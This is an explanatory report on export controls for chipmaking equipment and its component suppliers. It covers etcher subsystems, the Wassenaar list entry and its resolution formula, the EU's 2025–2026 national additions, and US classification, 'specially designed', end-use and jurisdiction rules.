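# Export controls on chipmaking equipment and the suppliers of its parts

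## How chipmaking machines are built, and who makes their parts

Export controls on chipmaking equipment require companies to get government permission before shipping certain machines, or parts for them, to certain countries or customers. The regulations use the term "semiconductor manufacturing equipment" for the machines that pattern, etch, coat, implant, clean and inspect silicon wafers. *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, traces the present policy to 2018, when the Trump administration restricted sales of American equipment to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip maker. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of a set of advanced machines to every buyer in China. Japan and the Netherlands followed with controls that partly match the American ones. McGuire worked on export controls at the White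 House and the State Department and now argues for stricter ones, which may affect his judgments of the rules.

### From AI processor to valve

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI processor and sends the design to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The fab builds the circuit layer by layer, which can take more than a thousand steps for an advanced chip. Each kind of step needs its own kind of machine. The companies that design and sell complete machines are called toolmakers. Their machines contain subsystems, which are working units such as a vacuum pump or a laser, and the subsystems contain components such as valves and sensors. According to McGuire, the most advanced lithography scanner, which prints circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, has over 100,000 parts. Any firm below the toolmaker in this supply chain is called a sub-tier supplier.

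The United States restricts exports of AI processors to limit other countries' supply. This works only while those countries cannot make their own, which is McGuire's main argument for restricting chipmaking machines as well. Equipment accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost of an advanced fab, by his figures, and five toolmakers hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Together, these three countries' governments can therefore regulate most of the supply.

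Other counts of the market differ slightly. The *Form 10-K* (2026) of Ichor Holdings, an American subsystem supplier, puts the top five companies' share of wafer fabrication equipment revenue at "over 70%", which is compatible with McGuire's range but less striking. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists six leading companies, adding Advantest of Japan, which makes machines for testing chips. McGuire overstates the five companies' position when he credits them with the whole market for advanced lithography. He also mentions Japanese makers of the older deep-ultraviolet scanners that advanced fabs still need, and Tokyo Electron does not sell scanners.

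Chinese toolmakers supplied 3.2 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2023, according to both McGuire and CSIS. McGuire puts their share of the Chinese market at 14 per cent, while CSIS puts it at 9.6 per cent and notes that the research firm Bernstein puts it at 15. These figures are three years old, and the global share had more than doubled since 2020. McGuire also estimates that a fab with only Chinese machines could probably make chips of the 90-nanometre generation, which went on sale in 2004. A fab is limited by its weakest machine, which in China is the lithography scanner, so this estimate is a poor guide to how good Chinese etchers or cleaning machines are.

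### Inside a plasma etcher

An etcher removes material from a wafer wherever a patterned mask leaves the surface bare. A plasma etcher does this with an electrically charged gas. Reactive atoms, often fluorine or chlorine, combine with the exposed material and carry it off as vapour, while ions driven straight down at the wafer keep the cut vertical. Most of a plasma etcher's subsystems are also used in the machines that deposit thin films.

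In the wafer handler, a robot arm first lifts the wafer out of a sealed carrier and places it in a small lock chamber, where a pump draws out the air. A second robot, working in vacuum, moves the wafer into one of several process chambers grouped around it. Each process chamber is a metal vessel, usually aluminium with a ceramic coating that resists the plasma, and pumps hold it at roughly a hundred-thousandth to a ten-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. A turbomolecular pump, whose blades spin at tens of thousands of revolutions a minute, sits close to the chamber and sweeps gas molecules out of it. A valve between the chamber and this pump opens and closes slightly to keep the pressure steady. A larger dry pump, often on the floor below the cleanroom, compresses the exhaust back to atmospheric pressure.

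Inside the chamber, the wafer lies on an electrostatic chuck, a ceramic plate with electrodes buried in it. A voltage on the electrodes holds the wafer flat without clamps, and helium in the thin gap behind the wafer carries heat into the cooled plate. The electrons in an etcher's plasma are hotter than the surface of the Sun. McGuire describes the gases this way, but apart from the electrons they are far cooler. The ions still heat the wafer, and because etching speed varies with temperature, the chuck has to keep the whole wafer at nearly the same temperature.

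The gas panel supplies the machine's process gases, each through its own line, and a fault in it causes defects on the wafer. Ultra Clean Holdings, which builds these panels, says in its annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2026) that a typical system combines filters, valves, regulators, pressure sensors and heaters with mass flow controllers, which measure and control the flow of each gas. Ichor advertises a controller that switches on or off in under a tenth of a second and can meter a flow of one hundredth of a cubic centimetre a minute.

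A radio-frequency generator turns mains electricity into an alternating current, commonly at 13.56 million cycles a second. The resulting field strips electrons from the gas and sustains the plasma. Many etchers have two or more generators, one mainly to set the density of the plasma and another to set how hard the ions strike. The plasma's electrical properties shift with the gas and the pressure, and a mismatch with the generator sends power back to it. A matching network, a box of adjustable capacitors and coils between the generator and the chamber, compensates for these shifts so that the power goes into the plasma.

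The toolmaker combines these units with its own chamber design, control software and process recipes. The machine continues to need replacement parts after it is sold, partly because plasma wears away the inside of the chamber. Ultra Clean has a separate business that cleans and recoats chamber parts at sites in South Korea, Taiwan, China and elsewhere. Restrictions on parts or this kind of service can therefore affect machines that a fab has owned for years.

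### Building to a drawing, selling from a catalogue

Ichor reports that most toolmakers outsource all or part of the design and manufacture of their gas panels to a few specialised suppliers. The two main American suppliers, Ichor and Ultra Clean, work largely as contract manufacturers. A contract manufacturer builds modules or whole machines to a toolmaker's design, and the toolmaker sells them under its own name.

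Ultra Clean, based in Hayward, California, makes products ranging from gas panels to process modules, which combine a chamber with its frame, gas supply, electronics and mechanics. Applied Materials and Lam Research accounted for 58.7 per cent of its revenue in 2025. It has manufacturing and engineering sites in four American states and in Israel, China, Malaysia, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Thailand, the Philippines and Czechia, and just over half of its 7,411 employees work in the Asia-Pacific region. For the larger modules, it names the Dutch firm VDL ETG and the Taiwanese firm Foxsemicon among its main competitors. Ichor, in nearby Fremont, gets 76 per cent of its sales from Applied Materials and Lam Research and has facilities in the United States, Singapore, Malaysia and Mexico.

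The customer generally owns what these companies design for it. Ichor's engineers work in their customers' design files and part-numbering systems. Ultra Clean warns investors that toolmakers can license the drawings to one of its rivals and may prevent it from moving production to a cheaper region. A contract manufacturer in this position has little freedom to sell the finished module to anyone else. If a rule stops Lam or Applied Materials from selling a machine, the manufacturer also loses the order for the module inside it. Ultra Clean says that past changes in US export rules have altered its business forecasts.

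Proprietary suppliers design their own subsystems and sell them to many toolmakers. MKS, based in Massachusetts, sells products for deposition, etching, cleaning, lithography and inspection, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, and believes that it "addresses" over 85 per cent of the equipment market. That figure refers to the range of machines it makes products for, not its share of sales. Its vacuum division covers pressure control, flow control, gas delivery and power generation, according to edgar.tools, a site that republishes company filings, so a single supplier can provide several of the subsystems in one etcher. Advanced Energy sells radio-frequency generators and matching networks, according to the trade directory Komachine. Outside the United States, Edwards makes vacuum pumps in Britain and elsewhere, VAT of Switzerland makes the valves that regulate chamber pressure, and the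 Japanese firms Horiba and Fujikin make flow controllers and high-purity valves.

MKS and Advanced Energy also sell outside the chip industry. MKS earned 43 per cent of its revenue from semiconductor customers in 2025. Advanced Energy earned $839.9 million of its $1,798.8 million revenue from semiconductor equipment, about 47 per cent, and another $587.3 million from data-centre computing. A regulator who wants to control a generator or a valve therefore has to consider buyers in other industries, a problem that hardly arises with a process module built to Lam's drawings.

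Many firms do some of both. Ichor holds patents on its flow controller and sells its own line of valves. Fujikin competes with Ultra Clean in individual components and in complete gas panels. MKS, already a sub-tier supplier, has contract manufacturers make some of its own products, which adds another tier below it. It is useful to know who owns a part's design, because the owner decides who else may buy the part.

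It is less clear how easily a toolmaker could replace one supplier with another. McGuire says that toolmakers often design their machines to accept competing subsystems from several vendors, and that Japan and the United States are the two largest sources of them. He concludes that Japanese sales to Chinese toolmakers weaken the American restrictions. Ichor's account of the business suggests that switching is harder. A toolmaker audits and qualifies each supplier, and once a subsystem is in a new machine, it often remains the only choice for 18 to 24 months, until sales are large enough to justify a second source. But that delay is partly a commercial habit, and a Chinese toolmaker that has just lost its American supplier has a strong reason to move faster. McGuire is probably right that Japanese sales weaken the restrictions, though switching suppliers may take longer than he implies.

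### Which item, which recipient, whose law

Most exports need no permission. Where a control applies, the exporter must apply for a licence, an official authorisation for a particular transaction or set of transactions, usually with limits on the item, quantity, recipient and use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on licences for chipmaking equipment. Whether a company needs a licence depends on three things, which an imaginary order can illustrate. A toolmaker in Shanghai wants to buy a radio-frequency generator that an American company makes at its plant in Malaysia.

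List-based controls apply to any item that matches a technical description on a government's published list. A part such as a generator may match an entry of its own. It may also fall under an entry for the machine it goes into, if the law treats it as a part made for that machine. If it matches no entry, the next question is who is buying it.

The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and McGuire says it now includes the vast majority of Chinese toolmakers. This type of control depends on who the end user is. An end-use control depends on the purpose, so the same generator could go freely to a maker of solar panels but need a licence if it were going to a fab for advanced chips. A country-wide control covers every recipient in China, whatever the use. McGuire prefers country-wide rules because they are simpler to run and make it harder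 for one Chinese company to pass goods to another, while a list of names never keeps up with new subsidiaries. Country-wide rules also cost exporters more. By McGuire's figures, every major toolmaker earns about 40 per cent of its revenue in China, and much of that comes from machines for older kinds of chip.

Malaysian law applies to the generator because it leaves from Malaysia. American law may also apply because of the parts or technology in it. The United States claims authority over re-exports, which are shipments of an item under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another. Shipping an American pump to a factory in Singapore is an export, and later shipping it to China as part of a machine is a re-export. Most other countries' export laws deal mainly with goods that leave their own territory. Ultra Clean tells its investors that US equipment-export rules apply to its operations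 in Asia, Europe and the Middle East, and that failing to get a licence could bring fines or an export ban.

A licence requirement falls short of a prohibition. Officials may weigh each application on its merits, which lawyers call case-by-case review. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows why its case deserves an exception. A policy of denial is stricter and allows almost no exceptions. Which policy applies can decide whether a fab gets its machines. When the Commerce Department put SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, on the Entity List in December 2020, the prohibition covered only items "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres and below, according to CSIS. Five years later, McGuire was still naming SMIC subsidiaries, including SMIC Tianjin, that were on the list but continued to receive equipment because their licensing policy was more permissive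 than their parent's.

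## The Wassenaar list entry for chipmaking equipment

Most countries that make chipmaking equipment base their lists of controlled goods on a text from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states. The group agrees by consensus on a list of arms and a list of dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* traces the group to COCOM, a body of 17 states that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Those states began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and reached agreement in December 1995. Russia joined as a founding member when Western governments wanted to ease its access to high technology.

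The Wassenaar Arrangement's members revise its lists every December in Vienna. Its *Control Lists* page lists the December 2025 edition as current, but the wording discussed here comes from the December 2022 edition, *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022). The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions changes to entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, but none for chipmaking machines. The statement is not presented as a full list of changes, so an exporter would still have to check the current text.

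### Machines, masks and parts

Category 3 of the dual-use list is electronics. Part A covers the products, part B the equipment that makes and tests them, part C materials, part D software, and part E technology, meaning know-how such as drawings and process data. Chipmaking equipment comes under entry 3.B.1, which has ten lettered paragraphs.

Paragraph a covers machines for epitaxy, the growth of a crystalline layer on a wafer. It includes machines that grow a layer of any material other than silicon, with a thickness uniform to within 2.5 per cent over 75 millimetres, and machines for two methods used mainly for compounds such as gallium arsenide. Paragraph b covers only specialised ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the wafer. One of its criteria is a hydrogen or helium beam of at least 20,000 electronvolts and 10 milliamps. An ordinary implanter that adds boron or phosphorus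 to silicon would normally meet none of the criteria.

Paragraph e covers vacuum wafer handlers that connect more than two different kinds of machine, provided those machines fall under a or b. Paragraph f covers lithography, which includes scanners, imprint machines that press a pattern into the surface, and electron-beam machines that write directly on masks or wafers. The last four paragraphs, g to j, cover masks, imprint templates and the blank plates used to make EUV masks.

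Paragraphs c and d are empty. Paragraph c covered plasma etchers until members stopped using it in 2015, and paragraph d covered machines that deposit films from vapour until 2011. The plasma etcher described earlier, with its gas panel, generator and chuck, therefore falls outside the entry. So does its wafer handler, because a note exempts handlers built to process wafers in parallel. By 2022 the shared list covered very little etching and deposition equipment, which makes up most of what Lam Research sells.

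The heading of 3.B.1 extends the entry to "specially designed components and accessories therefor". A part is covered only if its machine matches one of the lettered paragraphs and the part is specially designed for that machine. A mirror made for an EUV scanner meets both conditions. A standard vacuum gauge in the same scanner is not covered because it is not specially designed for the scanner. A generator designed for one model of plasma etcher is not covered because the etcher matches none of the lettered paragraphs. The list does not define "specially designed", so each government applies its own test.

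Parts D and E extend the entry to software and know-how for developing or producing the listed machines. A toolmaker may need a licence to send drawings for such a machine to a contract manufacturer abroad, even before any hardware is exported.

### The resolution formula

Paragraph f covers any scanner whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes every EUV machine. It also covers scanners with longer wavelengths if their "minimum resolvable feature size" is 45 nanometres or less. The list calculates this size with a formula:

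smallest printable feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. It cannot exceed 1 in air, and the best dry scanners reach 0.93. An immersion scanner fills the gap between lens and wafer with water, which raises the aperture to 1.35. K stands for everything else that affects the result, such as the angle of the illumination and the quality of the light-sensitive resist.

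Optics prevents K from falling below 0.25 when a scanner prints repeating parallel lines in a single exposure. Suppose the lines repeat every *p* nanometres. The mask splits the light into separate beams, which spread further apart as the pattern gets finer. Measured in the same units as the numerical aperture (NA), the gap between neighbouring beams is the wavelength divided by *p*. At least two beams must pass through the lens to form an image, and they can be no further apart than the lens's opposite edges, a distance of 2 × NA. The smallest possible *p* is therefore the wavelength divided by 2 × NA. Each line takes up half of *p*, so the narrowest line is 0.25 × wavelength ÷ NA, which corresponds to a K of 0.25.

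The Wassenaar text sets K at 0.35. The United States lowered K to 0.25 for its own list when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised its controls on chipmaking equipment. The results for three kinds of scanner are below.

| Scanner | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Result at K = 0.35 | Result at K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 193 nm | 0.93 | 73 nm | 52 nm |
| Immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm |
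| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 14 nm | 10 nm |

The Wassenaar value of K gives an immersion scanner a resolution of 50 nanometres, which needs no licence under this paragraph, while the American value gives 36 nanometres, which does. The scanner starts to need a licence when K falls to about 0.315. Because the heading also covers specially designed parts, using the American value also brings in a lens or wafer stage specially designed for an immersion scanner.

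No toolmaker could have improved a water-immersion scanner enough to bring it under the Wassenaar threshold of 45 nanometres. At K = 0.35, a machine with 193-nanometre light would need an aperture of 1.50 to reach that limit. The aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of the liquid, which for water at this wavelength is about 1.44. A dry scanner would need a K below 0.22, which is optically impossible in a single exposure. To control dry scanners, a government would have to raise the 45-nanometre limit or write a different test.

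The calculated figure can differ considerably from what a machine achieves in a fab. ASML specifies a resolution of 38 nanometres for its immersion scanners, which corresponds to a K of about 0.27, but the Wassenaar formula gives 50 nanometres for the same machines. Fabs can also print patterns finer than the calculated figure by exposing one layer several times. A K of 0.25 would give a figure closer to the machine's real limit, but only for a single exposure.

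The constant K has changed before. Britain's 1994 list, under the heading *3B Test, Inspection and Production Equipment*, used the same formula with K = 0.7, which would give a present-day immersion scanner a resolution of 100 nanometres. The realistic value of K fell as fabs learned to print finer features with the same optics. A control that depends on K needs regular updating, and all Wassenaar members must agree to each update.

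### From Vienna to national law

A Wassenaar decision has no legal force until a member writes it into its own law, which members do at different speeds. Global Affairs Canada based its 2024 guide to controlled exports on the December 2023 list. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) uses marks in the margin to identify the entries taken from Wassenaar. The European Union puts the entries into Annex I of its dual-use regulation. The European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) replaced that annex with a version that is binding in every member state and includes the Wassenaar list of December 2024. The new annex took effect in November 2025, almost a year after that list.

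The Wassenaar Arrangement leaves each licence to the exporter's government, so two members with identical lists can reach opposite decisions on the same order. Members exchange information on transfers but cannot block each other's sales, as COCOM's members could with sales to the Soviet bloc. If Japan refused to license a machine for a Chinese fab, the Netherlands could lawfully approve an equivalent one.

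Wassenaar's members include the home countries of all five leading toolmakers, as well as South Korea, Germany, Britain and Switzerland, which are important for chips or parts. China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not members. American suppliers build subsystems in several of these places, and Ultra Clean has sites in all five.

Some countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement also copy its list. Israel applies it through national law, and its defence ministry's export control site hosts the Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2021). In late 2025 Israel's Export Control Agency alerted exporters to the latest list changes, according to the law firm Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls*. Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia model their dual-use lists on the EU's, so they adopt the Wassenaar entries indirectly. China has its own list.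 Non-members that copy the Wassenaar list cannot vote on it or take part in the members' exchange of information. A copied list also shows only which goods need a licence, not how readily officials grant one.

### Russia's veto and the ways around it

Any member can block a change to the list. Russia has done so consistently since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the law firm Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025). There is less direct evidence than this claim suggests, because members do not publish who objected to what. The European Commission's White Paper of January 2024 referred only to "reports" of Russian blocking, as the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) notes.

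Members of the arrangement still agree on some changes. The European Commission's *2024 update EU control list dual use items* (2024) carried over Wassenaar decisions on noise-reduction equipment, signal analysers and converters. In December 2025 members removed the entries for underwater lights and certain temperature sensors. The 2025 changes that the National Law Review describes mostly relax controls, for instance by raising the threshold for rechargeable battery cells from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. Russia has little reason to oppose such changes, but it has a strong reason to oppose new entries. EU sanctions ban exports to Russia of everything in Annex I, so a new Wassenaar entry would in practice extend those sanctions.

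Governments that wanted new controls on chipmaking equipment therefore began adding matching entries to their national lists without a Wassenaar decision. *Technical Proposals*, an annex published on a Latvian government portal, gives an idea of what such entries look like. It describes itself as an addition to the controls already agreed in Wassenaar, and its subjects closely match those the EU added in 2025.

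The lithography proposal sets K at 0.25 and covers only scanners that can also align a new layer with an earlier one printed on the same machine to within 1.50 nanometres, a measure known as overlay. Changing K alone would have covered every modern immersion scanner, but the overlay limit excludes the less precise ones.

The annex also brings back controls on etchers. One test covers machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon, a step in making the newest transistors. The other covers machines that have all three of these features: a pulsed radio-frequency power source, a gas valve that switches in under 300 milliseconds, and an electrostatic chuck with at least twenty separately heated zones. Sub-tier suppliers sell products in all three areas. Ichor's flow controller switches in less than 300 milliseconds, so the valve criterion probably excludes few modern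 etchers, and coverage may depend on the chuck in most cases. Because the proposal comes under 3.B.1, it would also cover specially designed parts for these etchers.

In September 2024 the United States introduced new controls on chipmaking and quantum equipment, among other items, along with a licence exception that gave other countries a reason to match its entries. The exception, called Implemented Export Controls, lets exporters ship specified items without an individual licence to countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security recognises as having equivalent controls. A government that adopts the same entry spares its companies a wait for American licences. The exception does not align how those governments treat licence applications for exports to China.

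Under EU law, the Commission may add items to Annex I only if they reflect commitments that the member states have accepted under international regimes or treaties. If Russia blocked an entry in Vienna, the Commission had no Wassenaar decision to copy. The White Paper proposed that member states accept the commitment anyway, outside the consensus. They did so on 23 May 2025, and the Commission then added the items as a separate "500 series". Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025) says these are the first items on the EU list that the multilateral regimes had not agreed. According to Akin, they include equipment for lithography, etching, epitaxy and atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time.

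The Commission repeated the procedure in 2026. After further commitments that April, it added equipment for coating and developing EUV resist, inspecting EUV masks and cleaning single wafers, among other items. These entries took effect on 20 November 2026. Outside the EU, Britain adopted the 2025 additions within a week of their taking effect, according to Shibolet. Norway implements the EU annex as part of its own export regulation and, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026), is expected to follow the 2026 update.

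An Annex I entry applies in all 27 EU states, including Cyprus, which is not in Wassenaar. If only the Netherlands controls a machine, a similar one made in another EU country may need no licence. National authorities still decide on the licences for items in Annex I. Suppliers can generally export these items to nine trusted destinations, including the United States, Japan and Britain, under a standing EU authorisation. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not among the nine, so a European supplier may need an individual licence to send a listed part to a toolmaker's factory there.

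### Repairing the arrangement or working in a smaller group

CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* (Benson and Linafelter, spring 2026) stresses how much the Netherlands and Japan prefer multilateral controls. Both have adopted national lists of chipmaking equipment, so the paper is wrong to claim that neither government can control items that Wassenaar does not. EU law also expressly allows member states to go beyond Annex I, and the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) publishes their measures. Both governments do prefer multilateral controls, though, for practical reasons. A government that acts with 41 others is less exposed to Chinese retaliation, and its companies are less likely to lose orders to a competitor in a country that has not joined in.

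Wassenaar's broad membership also helps with controlling parts. A group of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would cover the five leading toolmakers, but not Swiss valves or British pumps. Israel and others already copy the Wassenaar text, directly or through the EU. They might be slower to adopt entries written by three governments with an obvious commercial interest in them.

Nobody has a convincing way to repair the Wassenaar Arrangement. Replacing consensus with majority voting would require consensus, and removing Russia would too, because the founding documents contain no procedure for expelling a member. Even if Russia cooperated more, some members could reasonably object to using the arrangement to slow China's production of AI processors, since it exists to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms and its founding document rules out targeting any particular state.

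Benson and Linafelter doubt that a smaller group would be easy to set up either. They think the Netherlands and Japan would need to do slow and demanding legislative work to join a "mini-regime" for deep-ultraviolet scanners. They add that the Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted staff travel to Wassenaar and lost experts who negotiated earlier agreements. The staffing problem is serious, but it would hamper a repair of Wassenaar at least as much. The legislative problem looks smaller because EU member states added two rounds of chipmaking controls in 2025 and 2026 without a new treaty, and other countries copied the first.

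A smaller group is therefore the better choice for new controls on chipmaking equipment, preferably one that includes the main suppliers of parts. Wassenaar's members still have little reason to abandon it. They can use it to correct old entries, and the new controls fit into its numbering and definitions, which makes them easier for other countries to adopt.

A smaller group could also try to agree on when to refuse a licence, which Wassenaar's members have never done. That would be much harder than agreeing on a value for K. ASML earned 27 per cent of its revenue in China in 2025, according to CSIS, and a common licensing policy would give other governments a say in those sales.

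## How US rules reach parts and foreign-made machines

The US Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of dual-use goods, go well beyond the Wassenaar list. An exporter considers the item, the recipient and jurisdiction in turn. The Commerce Department often amends the regulations; the text on jurisdiction discussed here dates from April 2026 and the definitions from August 2026.

### The control list entries

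Each entry on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The number 3B001 starts with the same 3 and B as Wassenaar's entry 3.B.1. A 0 as the next digit usually means that the control is for national security and comes from Wassenaar. A 9 usually means that the United States controls the item on its own, for reasons such as anti-terrorism or regional stability.

ECCN 3B001 covers the most tightly controlled machines for making chips, and 3B002 covers machines for testing and inspecting them. The American version of 3B001 is much longer than the Wassenaar one. It covers etchers in paragraph c and deposition machines in paragraph d, while Wassenaar's members have emptied both paragraphs in their version. It also applies the stricter value of K to scanners. Many of these additions first appeared in October 2022 in a separate entry, 3B090. The Bureau of Industry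 and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) moved them into 3B001 and 3B002.

Two looser entries followed in December 2024. ECCN 3B993 covers specified machines that fall short of 3B001, including immersion scanners with a less precise overlay. Base's *ECCN 3B993*, a web copy of the entry, also lists certain implanters for 300-millimetre wafers. ECCN 3B994 covers other equipment that "enables" the production of advanced chips. The US controls both entries for regional stability and anti-terrorism reasons, but not for national security.

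Most remaining chipmaking equipment falls under 3B991 or 3B992. Base lists only anti-terrorism as a reason for controlling 3B991 items, which does not by itself create a licence requirement for China. Items that are subject to the regulations but match no entry are called EAR99, and they rarely need a licence unless the recipient or the use is a problem.

### When a component is "specially designed"

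The headings of 3B001, 3B002, 3B993 and 3B994 extend each entry to "specially designed" components and accessories. The heading of 3B991 adds "parts", which the regulations define as single unassembled pieces. A ceramic ring for a 3B001 etcher may therefore fall outside 3B001, even if the electrostatic chuck it surrounds is covered.

Wassenaar leaves "specially designed" undefined, but the United States has had a detailed definition since October 2013. Exporters need it only where an entry contains the term, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014). The definition, in the Bureau's *Part 772*, starts broadly by covering any component for use in or with an item on the control list, even if the component contributes nothing important to the machine's performance.

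The definition then lists six grounds for releasing a component. Screws, washers, springs and wire are released whatever machine they go into. The Commerce Department can also release a component through a formal classification. For a supplier with several customers, the most useful ground is shared use, which releases a component that has the same function, performance, form and fit as one used in another machine. That other machine must have gone into production and must either be absent from the control list or be on it only for anti-terrorism reasons.

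Suppose an American supplier develops a radio-frequency generator for one model of etcher, which falls under 3B001, and sells it for no other machine. Because the generator is a component for a listed machine and none of the six grounds applies, it also falls under 3B001. The supplier needs a licence to send it to China, even as a replacement part.

If the toolmaker also uses the same generator in an older etcher that is in production and falls under 3B991, the shared use releases the generator from 3B001. It does not become EAR99, because 3B991 has its own clause on specially designed components. To be released from that clause too, the generator would also have to be used in a machine that falls under another anti-terrorism entry or in one that is not on the list at all, such as one for coating window glass.

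A generator used in both a 3B001 machine and a 3B993 or 3B994 machine would stay under 3B001, because the two newer entries are also controlled for regional stability. The December 2024 changes therefore affected components as well as machines. When the Commerce Department moves a machine from 3B991 to one of the newer entries, a component's use in that machine is no longer grounds for releasing it from 3B001.

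The supplier may alter the generator's casing or connectors to fit the controlled etcher without losing the release. A version that pulses its power faster loses the release because its performance no longer matches that of the shared generator. That version qualifies only if it is also used in an uncontrolled machine or meets another ground for release.

Some of the other grounds depend on the supplier's intent during development. A generator intended from the start for both controlled and uncontrolled etchers can qualify before either machine is in production. But the generator stays controlled unless the supplier has documents from the time of development, such as design concepts, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. Exporters usually classify their own products, so years may pass before an official asks for these documents.

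The test is sensible for valves and pumps with thousands of ordinary buyers, but it poorly measures how much a component helps a fab make advanced chips. An excellent generator can avoid the licence requirement because a toolmaker also fits it to an older machine, while a mediocre one with a single customer needs a licence. Suppliers of proprietary components benefit most, while a contract manufacturer's module for one controlled machine has no other use that would exempt it.

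### Controls on use and user

A component that passes these tests may still need a licence because of its destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* sets out section 744.23 of the regulations, which applies when an exporter has "knowledge" of a restricted use. Knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, and an exporter cannot avoid it by deliberately not asking.

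One restricted use is making chips at a plant in China that produces advanced-node chips. Logic chips qualify as advanced-node if they are of the 16/14-nanometre generation or smaller, or if they have non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the surface of the wafer. Flash memory qualifies if it has at least 128 layers. Working memory, or DRAM, qualifies if its cells are smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, it stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or it has more than 3,000 vertical connections through each chip. A plant that makes any of these needs a US licence for every item under US jurisdiction, including EAR99 items.

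Section 744.23 also requires a licence to send Chinese toolmakers items on the control list for use in developing or producing chipmaking equipment. If a Shanghai toolmaker wants to build the generator in the example into an etcher, the exporter needs a licence when the generator is classified as 3B991. This section does not require a licence if the generator is EAR99.

The same rule could have disrupted American toolmakers that buy parts from workshops in China. A toolmaker that sends such a workshop a listed item to build into a component is helping to produce chipmaking equipment there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore included a temporary general licence that let companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries send less sensitive items to Chinese workshops making parts for them. It did not cover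 parts made for Chinese toolmakers. The licence originally ran from 17 November 2023 to the end of 2025. Any later extension would appear in the general orders attached to the Bureau's *Part 736*.

For most Chinese companies on the Entity List, everything under US jurisdiction needs a licence, even an EAR99 generator. The EAR99 gap in section 744.23 therefore mainly helps toolmakers that are not on the list.

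US rules have traditionally treated a subsidiary as separate from its listed parent, so a new subsidiary can stay unlisted. In September 2025 the Commerce Department tried to change this with its Affiliates Rule, which extends a listed company's restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that listed owners' stakes are added together, so a foreign company owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another falls under the rule. Board seats and management rights do not count towards the threshold.

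The department suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 under a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports. The rule's suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the department extended it through 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule will return after that date unless the department extends the suspension again.

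The law firm Crowell & Moring also advises that exporters must still investigate when they know a customer has a listed owner. That may overstate their current duty, because the suspension also changes the part of the regulations that contains these warning signs. Ignoring a listed owner is still risky, though, because the owner may be the real recipient of the goods.

The controls continue after a machine arrives in China. If one fab passes it to another, the change of user counts as a transfer and may need its own licence. Some machines need a software key to keep running, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* gives a key the same classification as the hardware it unlocks. If the United States puts a fab on the Entity List after the fab has bought a machine, the toolmaker needs a licence to renew the key.

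US citizens, permanent residents and companies may also need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, including by shipping or servicing equipment, even if the goods are outside US jurisdiction. For example, an American engineer employed by a Chinese fab could need a licence to repair a Japanese etcher. Since 2023 the rules have largely exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or close allies, so the same engineer would not normally need a licence if employed by Tokyo Electron.

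### Jurisdiction over foreign-made machines

American law applies to anything in the United States and to American-made goods wherever they are. The United States needs another basis to claim jurisdiction over a machine built in South Korea, which can be either the machine's American content or the American technology behind it.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made machine going to China normally falls under US law if controlled American components and software make up more than 25 per cent of its value. A $4 million machine with $800,000 of such content is not covered, because the share is 20 per cent, but $1.2 million would bring the share to 30 per cent and the machine under the regulations. Toolmakers that rely on the threshold must do this calculation themselves and keep a record of it.

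In December 2024 the Commerce Department removed the threshold for many chipmaking machines. One of these machines can now fall under US law if it contains a single American-made chip from the electronics, computer or telecommunications categories of the control list, whatever the chip costs. Those categories include many ordinary chips that need no licence for China when sold separately.

Under foreign direct product rules, the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on equipment derived from that technology or software. The December 2024 changes included two such rules for chipmaking equipment (Federal Register, 2024). Both also cover a machine that merely contains something made in such a plant.

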